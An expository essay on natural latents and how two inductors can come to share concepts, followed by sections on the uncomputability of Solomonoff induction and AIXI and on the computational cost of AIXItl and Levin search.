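It is puzzling that a customer can order a drink just by pointing at one of the same kind. If there are 21 glasses in the bar, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways to decide which of the other twenty are the same kind as the one the customer chose. If the customer sorts drinks by colour and the bartender sorts them by alcohol content, a customer who points at a blue drink could receive a pink one of the same strength.

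### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose both inductors have recorded the same $n$ drinks as strings $x_1, \ldots, x_n$. Each looks for a string $\Lambda$ that summarises what the drinks have in common. A string $\phi_i$ holds the remaining details of drink $i$, such as the position of the ice, and a universal Turing machine $T$ rebuilds $x_i$ from $\Lambda$ and $\phi_i$.

A good summary $\Lambda$ of the drinks is called a natural latent if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires $\Lambda$ to contain everything that any of the drinks share, so that anyone who knows $\Lambda$ learns nothing more about one drink by looking at another. Redundancy requires $\Lambda$ to contain only information that every drink carries, so that anyone could recover $\Lambda$ from any single drink.

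For example, suppose three drinks are each a string of 10,000 bits that consists of the same 2,000-bit recipe and 8,000 random bits of its own. The shortest description of all three has 2,000 + 3 × 8,000 = 26,000 bits, and the shortest description of any one of them has 10,000. If $\Lambda$ is the recipe, we can reach both minimums.

Adding 500 bits of the first drink's details to $\Lambda$ leaves the joint description at 26,000 bits, because those bits have only moved from $\phi_1$ to $\Lambda$, so mediation holds. But a description of the second drink that begins with this $\Lambda$ has 10,500 bits, so $\Lambda$ is too large and redundancy fails. If $\Lambda$ contains only half the recipe, each drink on its own still takes 10,000 bits, so redundancy holds. But the joint description grows to 28,000 bits because all three $\phi$ strings must repeat the missing half, so $\Lambda$ is too small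 and mediation fails.

In symbols, and ignoring small logarithmic terms, $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation to within $\varepsilon$ bits if there are strings $\phi_i$ such that

$$\ell(\Lambda) + \sum_i \ell(\phi_i) \le K(x_1, \ldots, x_n) + \varepsilon, \qquad T(\Lambda, \phi_i) = x_i \text{ for every } i.$$

A possibly different string $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy to within $\varepsilon'$ bits if, for each drink separately, there is a string $\phi'_i$ such that

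$$\ell(\Lambda') + \ell(\phi'_i) \le K(x_i) + \varepsilon', \qquad T(\Lambda', \phi'_i) = x_i.$$

The main theorem connects the two. If $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy over the same drinks, then

$$K(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le O\big(\varepsilon + \varepsilon' + \log K(x)\big),$$

where $x$ is all the drinks together and the $O$ stands for an unspecified constant multiple. In other words, a short program can compute $\Lambda'$ from $\Lambda$. The logarithm is small when the recordings are detailed. In the three-drink example it is about 15 bits, compared with a recipe of 2,000.

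### Why one summary determines the other

The proof first shows that $\Lambda'$ can be recovered from any single drink $x_i$. Together, $\Lambda'$ and $\phi'_i$ form a nearly shortest program for $x_i$. A string has few shortest programs, so a particular one can be identified by its length and its place in the order in which programs of that length finish and print $x_i$. These two numbers take about $\log K(x_i)$ bits to write down. Given $x_i$, a program that contains them can run all the programs of the right length, pick out the correct one and read $\Lambda'$ from it.

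Mediation means that, once $\Lambda$ is given, the drinks share almost no other information. If two drinks shared another 300 bits, those bits would have to appear in both $\phi$ strings, and moving them into $\Lambda$ would shorten the joint description by 300 bits. That is impossible if the description is already within a few bits of the minimum.

Anything in $\Lambda'$ that is missing from $\Lambda$ would be recoverable from either drink alone, so the two drinks would share it. But the drinks share almost no information that $\Lambda$ lacks, so almost nothing in $\Lambda'$ can be missing from $\Lambda$.

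A natural latent is therefore the smallest summary that holds all the shared information, because every other string that satisfies mediation determines it. It is also the largest summary one could recover from each drink alone, because it determines every other string that satisfies redundancy. If the customer and the bartender have each found a natural latent, the theorem applies in both directions, so a short program can translate either summary into the other, though they may write the same recipe in different codes.

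This solves the puzzle if the bar serves only one kind of drink. The bartender makes a new drink by combining the summary with fresh random details. The customer's own summary describes the new drink as efficiently as it described the earlier ones, so the new drink doesn't surprise the customer.

### Sorting eight drinks into kinds

If a bar serves several kinds of drink, the inductors must also agree on how to group the drinks. With eight drinks, for example, both inductors try to divide them so that each group has a non-empty natural latent and the groups are independent, meaning that describing the groups together is no shorter than describing them separately. They find that drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 share a latent $\Lambda_a$, drinks 3 and 4 share $\Lambda_b$, and drinks 6 and 8 share $\Lambda_c$.

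No other division would work. If we draw a line between every two drinks that share information, every pair within a group gets a line, because both drinks carry that group's latent. No line runs between groups, because drinks in different groups are independent. The groups are therefore the clusters that the lines connect, and the lines depend only on the strings, which both inductors have. If drink 5 were grouped with drinks 3 and 4 instead, it would still share information with drinks 1, 2 and 7 in another group, and its new group would have no information common to all three drinks.

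When the customer points at drink 7, the bartender looks up its group, finds $\Lambda_a$ and uses it to make another drink. The two inductors' versions of $\Lambda_a$ are translations of each other, so the customer gets the kind of drink they expected.

A few sorting mistakes barely affect the latents, because the proof of agreement needs only two drinks from each group. The grouping is less robust, because the argument for it assumes that any two drinks either clearly share information or clearly do not. Nobody has yet worked out how well that argument holds in borderline cases.

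### What the inductors must already share

In a real bar, every drink is a liquid in a container, so a line would connect every pair and all eight drinks would form one group. The theory deals with this by giving $T$ access to a database of background knowledge, so that only information missing from the database counts as shared between drinks.

Both inductors need the same database of background knowledge. Suppose the bartender knows the chemistry of alcohol and the customer doesn't. That chemistry would explain some of what whisky and rum have in common in taste and smell. Without that explanation, the customer finds the two drinks linked and may count them as one kind, while the bartender may count them as two. The theory's proponents guess that most background knowledge is organised into natural latents, which would allow the inductors to agree on that too. This may be true, but the same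 problem then arises for the background knowledge.

The theorem also assumes that both predictors use the same Turing machine. If they don't, we have to add the length of an interpreter between the machines to the errors. This is harmless when the latents are very large, but if the interpreter has 10,000 bits and the recipe has 2,000, the bound allows the two recipes to be completely unrelated.

A more serious assumption is that the inductor's data is already divided into drinks. Nothing in its stream of bits marks where one glass ends and the next begins. *Abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic Markov* (2025) makes this objection to natural latents in general. The theory finds what separate strings have in common, but we also want to know why people treat a strawberry as one thing but never treat half a strawberry and half a table as one thing.

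Its alternative is to start with several complete predictors instead of several objects, and look for the shortest way to build all of them from shared functions. If two predictors each take 10,000 bits to describe but only 17,000 together, they have 3,000 bits in common, and some of those bits might encode a single procedure for forming beliefs about strawberries. This avoids dividing the world into objects in advance. However, the shared procedure is part of an analyst's joint description of the two predictors, and neither predictor has to contain it as a separate part.

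Compression also doesn't depend on what an agent cares about. Someone with a nut allergy needs to distinguish drinks with almond syrup from those without it, even if the syrup affects only a few bits of the recording. Two inductors with different needs might reasonably use different categories for the same eight drinks.

### Shared information that no latent can hold

Even with all these assumptions, a natural latent may not exist. Several objects have one only if all of them share whatever any two of them share. Suppose the first two of our three drinks came in glasses from the same chipped set, so they share 300 bits that the third lacks. $\Lambda$ would have to include those bits to satisfy mediation and leave them out to satisfy redundancy.

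A natural latent can fail to exist even with just two objects. The mutual information of two strings is the number of bits that knowing one of them saves in describing the other. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner proved that two sources can have a lot of mutual information even when no common message can be extracted from each of them. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) gives a new proof of their exact condition for when all of the mutual information can be extracted.

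*Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) gives the example of a random line and a random point on it, in a plane whose coordinates come from a finite number system with $2^{1000}$ elements. The point has two coordinates, so it takes about 2,000 bits to describe, and so does the line. But once the line is known, the point takes only 1,000 more bits, so the pair takes 3,000 and the mutual information is 1,000 bits.

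No string contains those 1,000 bits and can be computed both from the point alone and from the line alone. Such a string would leave about $2^{1000}$ possible points and $2^{1000}$ possible lines, and most of these points would have to lie on most of these lines. This is impossible because only one line passes through any two different points.

Ordinary noise has a similar effect. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) describes two people watching a room through cameras in opposite corners. The natural latent should be whatever is in the room, but one percent of noise is enough to rule out an exact one. For example, if someone copies a random string of a million bits and flips one percent of the bits in the copy, the two strings still share about 92% of their information, but nobody could compute a substantial message from each string separately and be sure of getting the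 same one. According to *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026), the same is true of almost every pair of related variables.

The theory therefore depends on approximation. If we use the original string as the latent for the noisy pair, mediation holds exactly but redundancy fails by about 81,000 bits out of a million. Whether that is close enough depends on the purpose. The inductors also have no general method for checking how close they are, because both conditions refer to shortest descriptions, which no program can reliably find.

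### The version for probabilities

The 2025 paper replaces shortest programs with probabilities. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable quantities, but each explains them with their own latent variable. Each latent satisfies mediation, meaning that the two observables are statistically independent once that latent is known. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever such latent Bob uses.

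Alice can be certain that her latent is computable from Bob's exactly when hers is natural, meaning that each observable alone determines it. Naturalness is sufficient for the same reason as before. It is also necessary, because Bob might use the first or the second observable as his latent. Both choices satisfy mediation, so Alice's latent has to be computable from either one.

Their standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Any chunk of the gas large enough to measure gives nearly the same temperature, and given that temperature, the exact positions of molecules in one chunk carry almost no information about those in a distant chunk. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent.

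They also work out the errors for a coin of unknown bias. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether the majority were heads or tails, then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch usually has the same majority, and on average it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, so the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most twice 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the majority.

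The theorem allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not for small disagreements between Alice and Bob about what they will observe. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows this with a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$, so only about 50 bits of evidence would change either one's mind. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty.

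One reader doubted that this is a defect, since a single clever experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up brain activity. That seems to describe Alice and Bob fairly, because they believe in very different channels. But it also means that two agents whose beliefs are close by the usual measure may share no concepts. The shortest-program version avoids this problem because the customer and the bartender summarise the same recorded strings, and a difference between their priors only adds to the error. But it has to assume that they have the same recordings.

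A looser form of redundancy requires only that once you have seen one observable, the other gives no further information about the latent. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that whenever a latent meeting this looser condition exists, one meeting the stricter condition exists too. They report a fatal flaw in the proof in an update to the post that announced the paper, also called *Natural Latents*.

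### Whether an ordinary inductor has these latents

The inductors in the bar split a recording into $\Lambda$ and $\phi$ and sort drinks into groups, and standard Solomonoff induction does neither. The theorem guarantees that agents that carry out this extra search get matching results if they succeed. It does not show that the standard mixture contains natural latents as separate parts or uses them to predict.

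Any good model of the drinks determines the latent, but this doesn't show that the model contains the latent as a concept. By the definition of redundancy, someone could compute the latent from one drink with a few extra bits, and so from a plain recording of that drink, which contains no concepts. The program that does so is short but may be extremely slow. The one in the proof would have to run up to $2^{10{,}000}$ programs to recover the recipe from a single drink. Information that takes so much work to extract is hardly stored in the recording for reuse.

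The shortest program for all three drinks is a better place to look. It has to reuse the recipe's 2,000 bits, because writing them out three times would make it longer. One such program stores the recipe once and adds 8,000 bits of detail for each drink, for a total of 26,000 bits. Another stores the first drink whole, in 10,000 bits, and makes each of the other two by copying what it shares with the first and adding 8,000 bits, which also comes to 26,000. This second program treats the other drinks as variations on the first and has no separate recipe. The universal prior gives the two programs similar weights, and they make the same predictions.

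Wentworth and Lorell give a reason why many minds might use natural latents. A natural latent is the least information that one part of the world provides for predicting another, so a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow internal channel would tend to form one. Condensation, which has a more general agreement theorem, also concerns agents that benefit from retrieving little information at a time, but an ideal inductor has no limit on how much information it can retrieve or pass through internally.

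### Whether shared concepts come from communication

In reality, the customer and the bartender would see each glass from opposite sides, and a Solomonoff inductor predicts only its own sensory input. For both of their models to include the same glass, each would need something like a description of the room that doesn't depend on who is looking, and instructions for finding one observer's point of view within it.

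A critic of the theory doubts that Solomonoff induction would favour programs of this kind. We may expect it to only because we think of it as intelligent, and intelligent people describe the world objectively. But people may have learned to do that because they need to talk to each other. An inductor has no such need, and could describe everything from its own point of view. On this account, language developed to translate between private views of the world, and people share the concepts it expresses because they shaped them for that purpose.

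The theory's defenders granted that this was a new and interesting point. They replied that concepts people can share are the natural ones to understand first, and that there is a reasonable chance that even Solomonoff inductors would make little use of private concepts in a realistic environment. Neither side offered a proof.

Compression seems to explain part of what the critic attributes to communication. Suppose an inductor walks around a chair and receives a hundred views of it. Describing the views separately would take 5,000 bits each, or 500,000 in total. A model of the chair's shape might take 20,000 bits, plus 50 for each viewpoint, for a total of 25,000. The inductor would therefore favour programs that include a lasting chair, even with no one to talk to. But those programs could be about as short if they recorded the chair's position relative to the inductor's eyes and updated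 it with every step. So the critic's argument only weakly explains why we believe in chairs, though it is much stronger when applied to our habit of describing rooms without reference to our own position.

Communication can also produce agreement when observation alone can't. *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* (2017) considers two parties who each hold one of two related strings. Working separately, they may be unable to extract the information the strings share, even with some extra bits of help, but they can do it if they exchange messages. For example, if one party held the random point and the other held the line through it, they could agree on a 1,000-bit string only by communicating.

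## Why the ideal agent cannot be computed

The two inductors in the bar example compare drinks by finding shortest programs, which no machine can do in every case. The weights in Solomonoff induction have the same problem. Whether such an ideal is useful depends on how far it is from being computable and on which of its properties remain in the versions we can run.

### Approaching the prior from below

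A computer can approach $M(x)$ in stages. At stage $s$, it runs every program of up to $s$ bits for $s$ steps and adds up the weights of those that print $x$. The estimate never falls, because a program can't erase what it has printed. Mathematicians call a quantity lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below in this way.

We can also limit the missing weight from above, but this limit may never shrink to zero. Suppose $x$ has ten bits. A program that has printed a different ten bits will never print $x$, so we can subtract its weight from 1 to get a ceiling on $M(x)$. If every program eventually printed ten bits, the floor and the ceiling would meet. But if a program prints six bits and then nothing more, its weight stays in the gap between them forever.

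If we could compute $M$ to any accuracy, we could solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program $q$ ever stops, we would write a new program that runs $q$ and prints a 1 if $q$ stops. If the new program is 30 bits long, it adds $2^{-30}$ to $M(1)$ if $q$ stops, and nothing otherwise. Given $M(1)$ to within $2^{-32}$, we could run the stages until the estimate was less than $2^{-30}$ below the true value. If the new program had printed nothing by then, $q$ must run forever, because otherwise the new program's weight would eventually push the total above $M(1)$. Turing proved that no program can settle this question for every $q$, so no program can compute $M(1)$ to any accuracy we ask for.

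Predictions are harder still, because each one is a ratio of two rising estimates. Suppose only the 5-bit and 8-bit programs from the earlier example have been found to print 0101010101 so far. Together they give a probability of 8/9 that a 0 comes next. If a slow 4-bit program then prints the same ten bits followed by a 1, the probability of a 0 drops to 8/25, or 0.32. If an even slower 3-bit program later prints the ten bits followed by a 0, the probability rises to 40/57, or 0.70. The estimates eventually settle, so the predictions are limit computable. But as Sterkenburg points out, we can't be sure that a later estimate is better than an earlier one.

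### Counting quantifiers

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks uncomputable problems by how many times their definitions switch between "there is" and "for every" before reaching a condition that a program can check.

The claim that $M(x)$ is greater than 1/100 means that there is a stage at which the estimate passes 1/100. It needs one "there is", which puts it in the class $\Sigma_1$. A program can confirm such a claim by waiting, but can't refute it. The claim that a program never stops means that for every step, the program is still running at that step. The "for every" puts it in $\Pi_1$, whose claims a program can refute but not confirm. The claim that a program prints forever needs both phrases, because it means that for every number $n$ there is a step by which the program has printed $n$ bits. That is a $\Pi_2$ claim, and in general waiting will neither confirm nor refute it. A claim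 that needs both phrases but starts with "there is" belongs to $\Sigma_2$, and each further switch between the phrases raises the number by one.

A problem belongs to $\Delta_n$ if we can define it in both ways at level $n$. The computable problems are $\Delta_1$, since a program can search for both a confirmation and a refutation until it finds one. The limit-computable problems are $\Delta_2$. Above that level, an ordinary computer cannot converge to the answer without an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about halting.

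Solomonoff's predictions are in $\Delta_2$. We could try to improve them by leaving out the silent programs, which cause the trouble, and mixing only those that print forever. But whether a program prints forever is a $\Pi_2$ question, and we would have to answer it for each one. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the resulting predictions are in $\Delta_3$ and, on some universal machines, are not limit computable.

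### How far out of reach AIXI is

Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal agent must be limit computable. A limit-computable function has an anytime algorithm, a program that gives a provisional answer whenever we interrupt it. Without one, they say, the ideal would be useless as a guide to practical research. Hutter had earlier described AIXI as limit computable, but he and Leike found that AIXI as usually defined is not limit computable when it looks infinitely far ahead. They trace this to two causes.

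The first is ties between actions. When two actions have exactly the same value, either will do, but a program may never be able to determine that they are equal. Its estimates can keep crossing, so the action it recommends can keep changing. Leike and Hutter therefore settle for an ε-optimal agent, whose expected reward is always within a small amount ε of the best possible. A program can then keep its current choice until another action looks better by a fixed margin. Because the estimates converge, it changes its choice only a finite number of times. The agent can also reduce ε towards zero over time, so it loses very little reward.

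The second cause is that environments can end, because an environment program may stop producing output, just as programs in Solomonoff's mixture may. The usual "iterative" definition of value adds up the rewards received by cycle $m$, counting only the futures in which the environment is still running at cycle $m$, and then takes the limit as $m$ grows. (Later rewards count for less, which keeps the total finite.) This definition therefore ignores rewards from an environment that later ends. For example, if one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and leads to an endless future with no further rewards, the iterative agent chooses the second action.

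Leike and Hutter's alternative, the "recursive" definition, counts every reward the agent receives, whatever happens afterwards. It makes the agent choose the reward of 1 and lowers the agent's place in the hierarchy. Under the iterative definition, the total can fall as $m$ grows, because more environments end. Saying that the value is above a number $q$ therefore means that for every cycle there is a later one at which the total is above $q$, which is a $\Pi_2$ claim. Under the recursive definition, with no negative rewards, the total can only rise. The value is then a ratio of two quantities that a program can approach from below, like one of Solomonoff's predictions.

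The table shows the levels that Leike and Hutter proved to be high enough for each agent.

| Agent | How far it looks ahead | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, iterative value | Forever | $\Delta_4$ | $\Delta_3$ |
| AIXI, iterative value | Fixed lifetime | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
| AIXI, recursive value | Forever or fixed lifetime | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
| An agent that knows its environment, which never ends | Forever or fixed lifetime | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ |

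The ε-optimal agent with recursive value meets their requirement even when it looks infinitely far ahead. They proved that the agents in the top row are not limit computable for some universal machines. Their lower bounds for the other exact versions of AIXI are weaker, so those agents may be easier to approximate than the table suggests.

The bottom row shows that planning is not what makes AIXI uncomputable. An agent that knows its environment, and knows that the environment will never end, can compute a nearly optimal plan, though this may take an impractical amount of time. If the environment may end, knowing it is not enough. Leike and Hutter construct one such environment in which an agent that uses the iterative definition faces problems well above the limit-computable level, even if it knows the environment fully.

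No version of AIXI is computable on any universal machine. Suppose one were. Someone could then write an environment that runs a copy of AIXI, gives no reward while the agent does what the copy does, and gives a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first does something else. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight $w$ in AIXI's mixture. AIXI acts as its copy does, receives no reward, and learns to expect none, so its expected reward eventually falls below $w$. But it could expect at least $w$ by doing something else, because this environment would then give full reward. An agent that maximises expected reward would therefore depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

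### A sequence that defeats each predictor

For any computable predictor, we can construct a computable sequence that it predicts wrongly at every step. We run the predictor to get its prediction for the first bit and write down the opposite. We then give it that bit as input, write down the opposite of its prediction for the second bit, and continue forever. The sequence is computable because generating it only requires running the predictor and flipping each prediction.

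For example, suppose a predictor always predicts the more common bit so far, or 0 when there is a tie. It first predicts 0, so we write 1. It then predicts 1, so we write 0, which makes a tie, and the pattern repeats. The predictor gets every bit of the resulting sequence, 101010…, wrong, even though the pattern is easy to continue.

If the predictor gives probabilities, we write down whichever bit it assigns the lower probability. The predictor then loses at least one bit of log loss at every step, while the program that generates the sequence loses none. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. He concluded that no computable method can detect every computable pattern. Solomonoff induction can detect them all, so it can't be computable.

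A weaker goal is a predictor that eventually learns every sequence up to some level of complexity. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018) shows that such a predictor must itself be complex. Any predictor fails on the sequence generated by running it and reversing each of its predictions. The program for this sequence is the predictor plus a short instruction, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A 500-bit predictor must therefore fail on some sequence whose complexity is not much more than 500 bits. To learn every sequence with a complexity of up to $n$ bits, a predictor needs about $n$ bits itself. This holds even with unlimited data and computing time, and a similar result holds if we limit the time allowed for each bit.

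Legg also describes a predictor that comes close to this minimum. It stores one number, $h$, the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that print forever. To predict the next bit, it runs all the programs of up to $n$ bits until $h$ of them have printed a bit at that position, then copies the bit from one whose earlier output fits the data. After enough data, only the programs that print forever get that far, so the predictor never has to wait for one that has stopped printing. For $n = 1{,}000$, storing $h$ takes about 1,021 bits. But no general method can find $h$, because that would mean working out which programs print forever, so nobody has a general way to write the predictor, even though it exists mathematically.

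In his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) describes the practical methods people had derived from Solomonoff induction and AIXI as "a mere shadow of their original founding theory". He argues that no very general predictor can be simple, and uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that we can't discover the most powerful predictors mathematically.

However, Legg's result applies only to predictors that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A short program that looks for repetition can learn any repeating sequence, even one whose repeated block is a million random bits. A simple predictor can therefore do very well in a world whose patterns suit it.

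### A dilemma for approximations

Sterkenburg notes that defenders of Solomonoff induction usually answer two objections with replies that conflict. When critics say the choice of universal machine is arbitrary, defenders reply that the predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate. When critics say the method is uncomputable, defenders reply that we can use a computable approximation.

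Two Bayesian predictors both assign probability one to their predictions converging only if they assign probability zero to the same events. Any two universal priors do, but two computable approximations may not. For any computable approximation, there is an infinite sequence in which it never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. Another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. If the sequence occurs, the second approximation will eventually give each correct bit a probability close to one, while the first never will, so their predictions won't converge however much data they share.

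A defender must therefore either keep the guarantee of convergence and accept a predictor that nobody can run, or use an approximation and find another justification for the universal machine and the method of approximating it.

It is hard to see what would make an uncomputable prior the one a physical agent holds if everything the agent does follows from a computable one. A defender could reply that the uncomputable prior is what the agent really believes and the approximation is only a tool for reporting those beliefs, just as two people whose calculators round pi differently don't disagree about pi. But this doesn't explain where a physical agent would get those beliefs.

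We could also accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. These would converge, but they would all miss some of the same computable patterns, and Solomonoff induction was supposed to miss none. Many Bayesians would accept this, because they think every prior contains substantial assumptions. For them, the dilemma is a problem only for the claim that one prior is objective. This reading seems right. The dilemma doesn't show that approximations predict badly, and two of them may agree on everything anyone will ever observe.

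### Whether any predictor is universal

Sterkenburg distinguishes two meanings of "universal" here. A predictor is universally reliable if its predictions converge to the truth whenever the source is computable. It is universally optimal if it does about as well as any method that anyone could use, whatever the source. Optimality is attractive because it assumes nothing about nature, which may not be computable, and requires only that our methods are.

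A mixture of all computable predictors performs almost as well as each of them on every sequence. But the mixture is not computable, so no one could use it. Leonid Levin's rigorous version of Solomonoff's theory tries to avoid this problem by enlarging the pool of predictors to include every prior that a program can approximate from below, even if its probabilities add up to less than one. The mixture of these priors can also be approximated from below, so it belongs to the pool. But the predictions derived from it cannot, as Sterkenburg shows with another version of the diagonal argument.

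Sterkenburg argues that limit computability is too weak to make a predictor usable. A forecaster who has to announce a probability today can't wait for the estimates to settle, and so needs a rule for when to stop. If the rule is computable, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and it fails on some computable sequence. If the rule is uncomputable, nobody can follow it. He concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

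He also doubts that the ideal can guide people who want to approximate it. For any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine and a set of limits that make the predictor count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore amounts to little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks researchers would do better to ask which assumptions their methods depend on and when those assumptions hold.

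This seems right about universality, but it understates what an approximation can keep. The bound on extra loss holds for any mixture, including one over a limited pool of computable predictors. Enlarging the pool extends the bound to more predictors, though never to all computable ones, and the bound doesn't determine which predictors to include.

### Whether an uncomputable ideal is useful

Yudkowsky (2021), in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, uses the history of chess to argue that a method requiring infinite computation can still tell us something about machines that can exist. Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly, by working through every possible continuation. It took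 many new ideas before a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but Shannon already understood what the machine had to do, which Poe had not. On this view, Solomonoff induction gives us the same kind of understanding of learning from evidence.

One reader of the dialogue objected that Solomonoff induction differs from Shannon's perfect chess player. The perfect player needs an enormous but finite search, and Shannon also described a cut-down version that could play passable chess on a machine of his own time. Solomonoff induction needs an infinite computation. We can truncate it by considering only programs up to some maximum length, but the reader argued that any limit high enough to be useful would still need more computation than the observable universe could perform. The number of programs supports this, since there are about $4 \times 10^{90}$ programs of up to 300 bits, which is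 less than 40 characters of text, and only about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

Someone replied that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences is already a useful truncated inductor, since people look up the first few terms of a sequence there to find rules that might continue it. It is a good example, but it supports the objection. Mathematicians made the search feasible by choosing entries they found interesting instead of running all short programs.

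Another reader compared Solomonoff induction to sorting a list by trying every possible order until one is sorted. That procedure defines the task exactly, which is what Yudkowsky values, but it is no help in finding a fast method. Chess may be an unusually favourable example, because Shannon's practical method was a shortened form of his perfect one.

The objector thought the ideal had some value, and suggested truncating it so that it needs only finite computation. At step $N$, a computer runs all programs of up to $N$ bits for $N$ steps and predicts with those that fit. The predictions improve in the long run, but there is still no limit on their error at any given step. If slow programs also received less weight, a program that had run for a long time without printing anything could change the prediction only slightly, and the computer could work out how far its prediction might be from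 the new ideal.

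## What time-limited versions cost

An approximation with limits on program length and running time always finishes, but it may take far too long. It spends that time learning which environment the agent is in and planning what to do there. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes planning problems from reinforcement learning. In a planning problem, the agent starts with a correct description of its environment and has to find a good plan with limited computation. In reinforcement learning, the agent also has to work out the description.

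### The cost of planning

Suppose an agent knows its environment perfectly and plans 20 steps ahead. At each step it can take any of 10 actions and may then receive any of 10 percepts (a percept is an observation together with a reward). Each step multiplies the number of possible futures by 100, so a full plan has $100^{20}$, or $10^{40}$, futures to examine. A computer that examined $10^{18}$ futures a second would need about 300 trillion years.

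Many problems don't need full planning. An agent that only predicts a sequence doesn't influence what comes next, so it loses nothing by considering only its next reward, as Hutter explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Planning also takes little computation if the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action, as most reinforcement learning research assumes. The agent can start with the last step, find the best action for each of the 10 percepts, and work backwards. Twenty steps take about 20 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 20,000 calculations. AIXI can't use this method because it allows for environments in which the whole history matters.

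An agent can also save computing time by looking less far ahead, but how much reward it loses depends on the environment. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent that works for $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row can then take $l$ days off, and only days off earn a reward. An agent that lives 110 days should work for 10 days and rest for 100. To find that plan by full search, it would have to compare $2^{110}$ (about $10^{33}$) sequences of work and rest. An agent that plans in blocks of six days compares only 64 sequences for each block. It works for two days and rests for four in each block, which gives it about 73 days off in total. An agent that lives forever never takes a day off, because it can always earn a longer holiday by working one more day.

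If the agent doesn't know its environment, learning multiplies the computation needed for planning. Hutter's technical report *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* considers environments that a program of up to $l$ bits can simulate in a limited time. A universal agent for all these environments needs about $2^l$ times as much computation as an agent built for one of them. With $l = 100$, the $10^{40}$ futures become about $10^{70}$ pairs of a future and a program.

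### How AIXItl chooses between programs

AIXItl avoids listing futures by moving any planning into its programs. Each program in AIXI simulates an environment, whereas each program in AIXItl is a complete agent that reads the history and prints an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn from then on. AIXItl runs all the programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

Without a check on these estimates, AIXItl could follow a program that reports an enormous estimate and acts at random. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter therefore admits a program only if there is a proof that its estimate never exceeds its true expected reward under AIXI's mixture. Before it acts, AIXItl goes through all possible proofs of up to $l_P$ bits and keeps every program of up to $l$ bits for which it finds such a proof. Every cycle, it runs each of these programs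 for at most $t$ steps and follows the one with the highest estimate.

A program that underestimates its own value can qualify for selection but will rarely be chosen. A program that always prints zero can also qualify, because AIXItl assumes that rewards are never negative. According to *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018), AIXI itself does not need this assumption.

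Judged by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as every program it admits. But because it requires proof, it may pass over a superb chess program whose strength nobody can prove. AIXItl can admit that program only if it outputs a low estimate, and may then follow a weaker program with a higher estimate that can be proved.

There are about $2^l$ programs of up to $l$ bits, and each may run for $t$ steps, so a cycle takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. If $l$ is 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, and $t$ is a million, a cycle takes about $10^{36}$ steps, or some 40 billion years at $10^{18}$ steps a second. A computer twice as fast could handle programs only one bit longer in the same time.

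The preparation takes even longer. Checking all the proofs takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, and $l_P$ has to be larger than $l$ because a proof about a program must include the program. With $l_P = 200$, that comes to about $6 \times 10^{64}$ steps, though AIXItl has to do this only once.

A program limited to a million steps can't compare $10^{40}$ futures, so the program AIXItl selects has to plan with less computation, perhaps by using concepts. But AIXItl's own search takes just as long whether or not the programs contain concepts.

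### Levin search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described an efficient way to search through all programs for one that solves a given problem, when the answer is easy to check. In factoring, for example, it is hard to find the two primes whose product is a given 600-digit number, but checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication.

Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives each program $p$ a share $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the computing time, equal to its weight in the universal prior. It checks everything they print and stops at the first correct answer. If finding and checking an answer with program $p$ takes $T$ steps, Levin search takes at most $2^{\ell(p)} \cdot T$ steps. For example, it is slower than any given method of factoring by at most a constant factor, even one nobody has discovered yet.

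However, the constant can be enormous. If the best method is a 50-bit program that takes 1,000 steps, the search takes up to about $10^{18}$ steps, or one second on the computer above. If the program has 100 bits and takes the same number of steps, the search could take 40 million years. Each additional ten bits multiplies the limit by about a thousand, which is why Solomonoff wanted to give useful concepts short codes.

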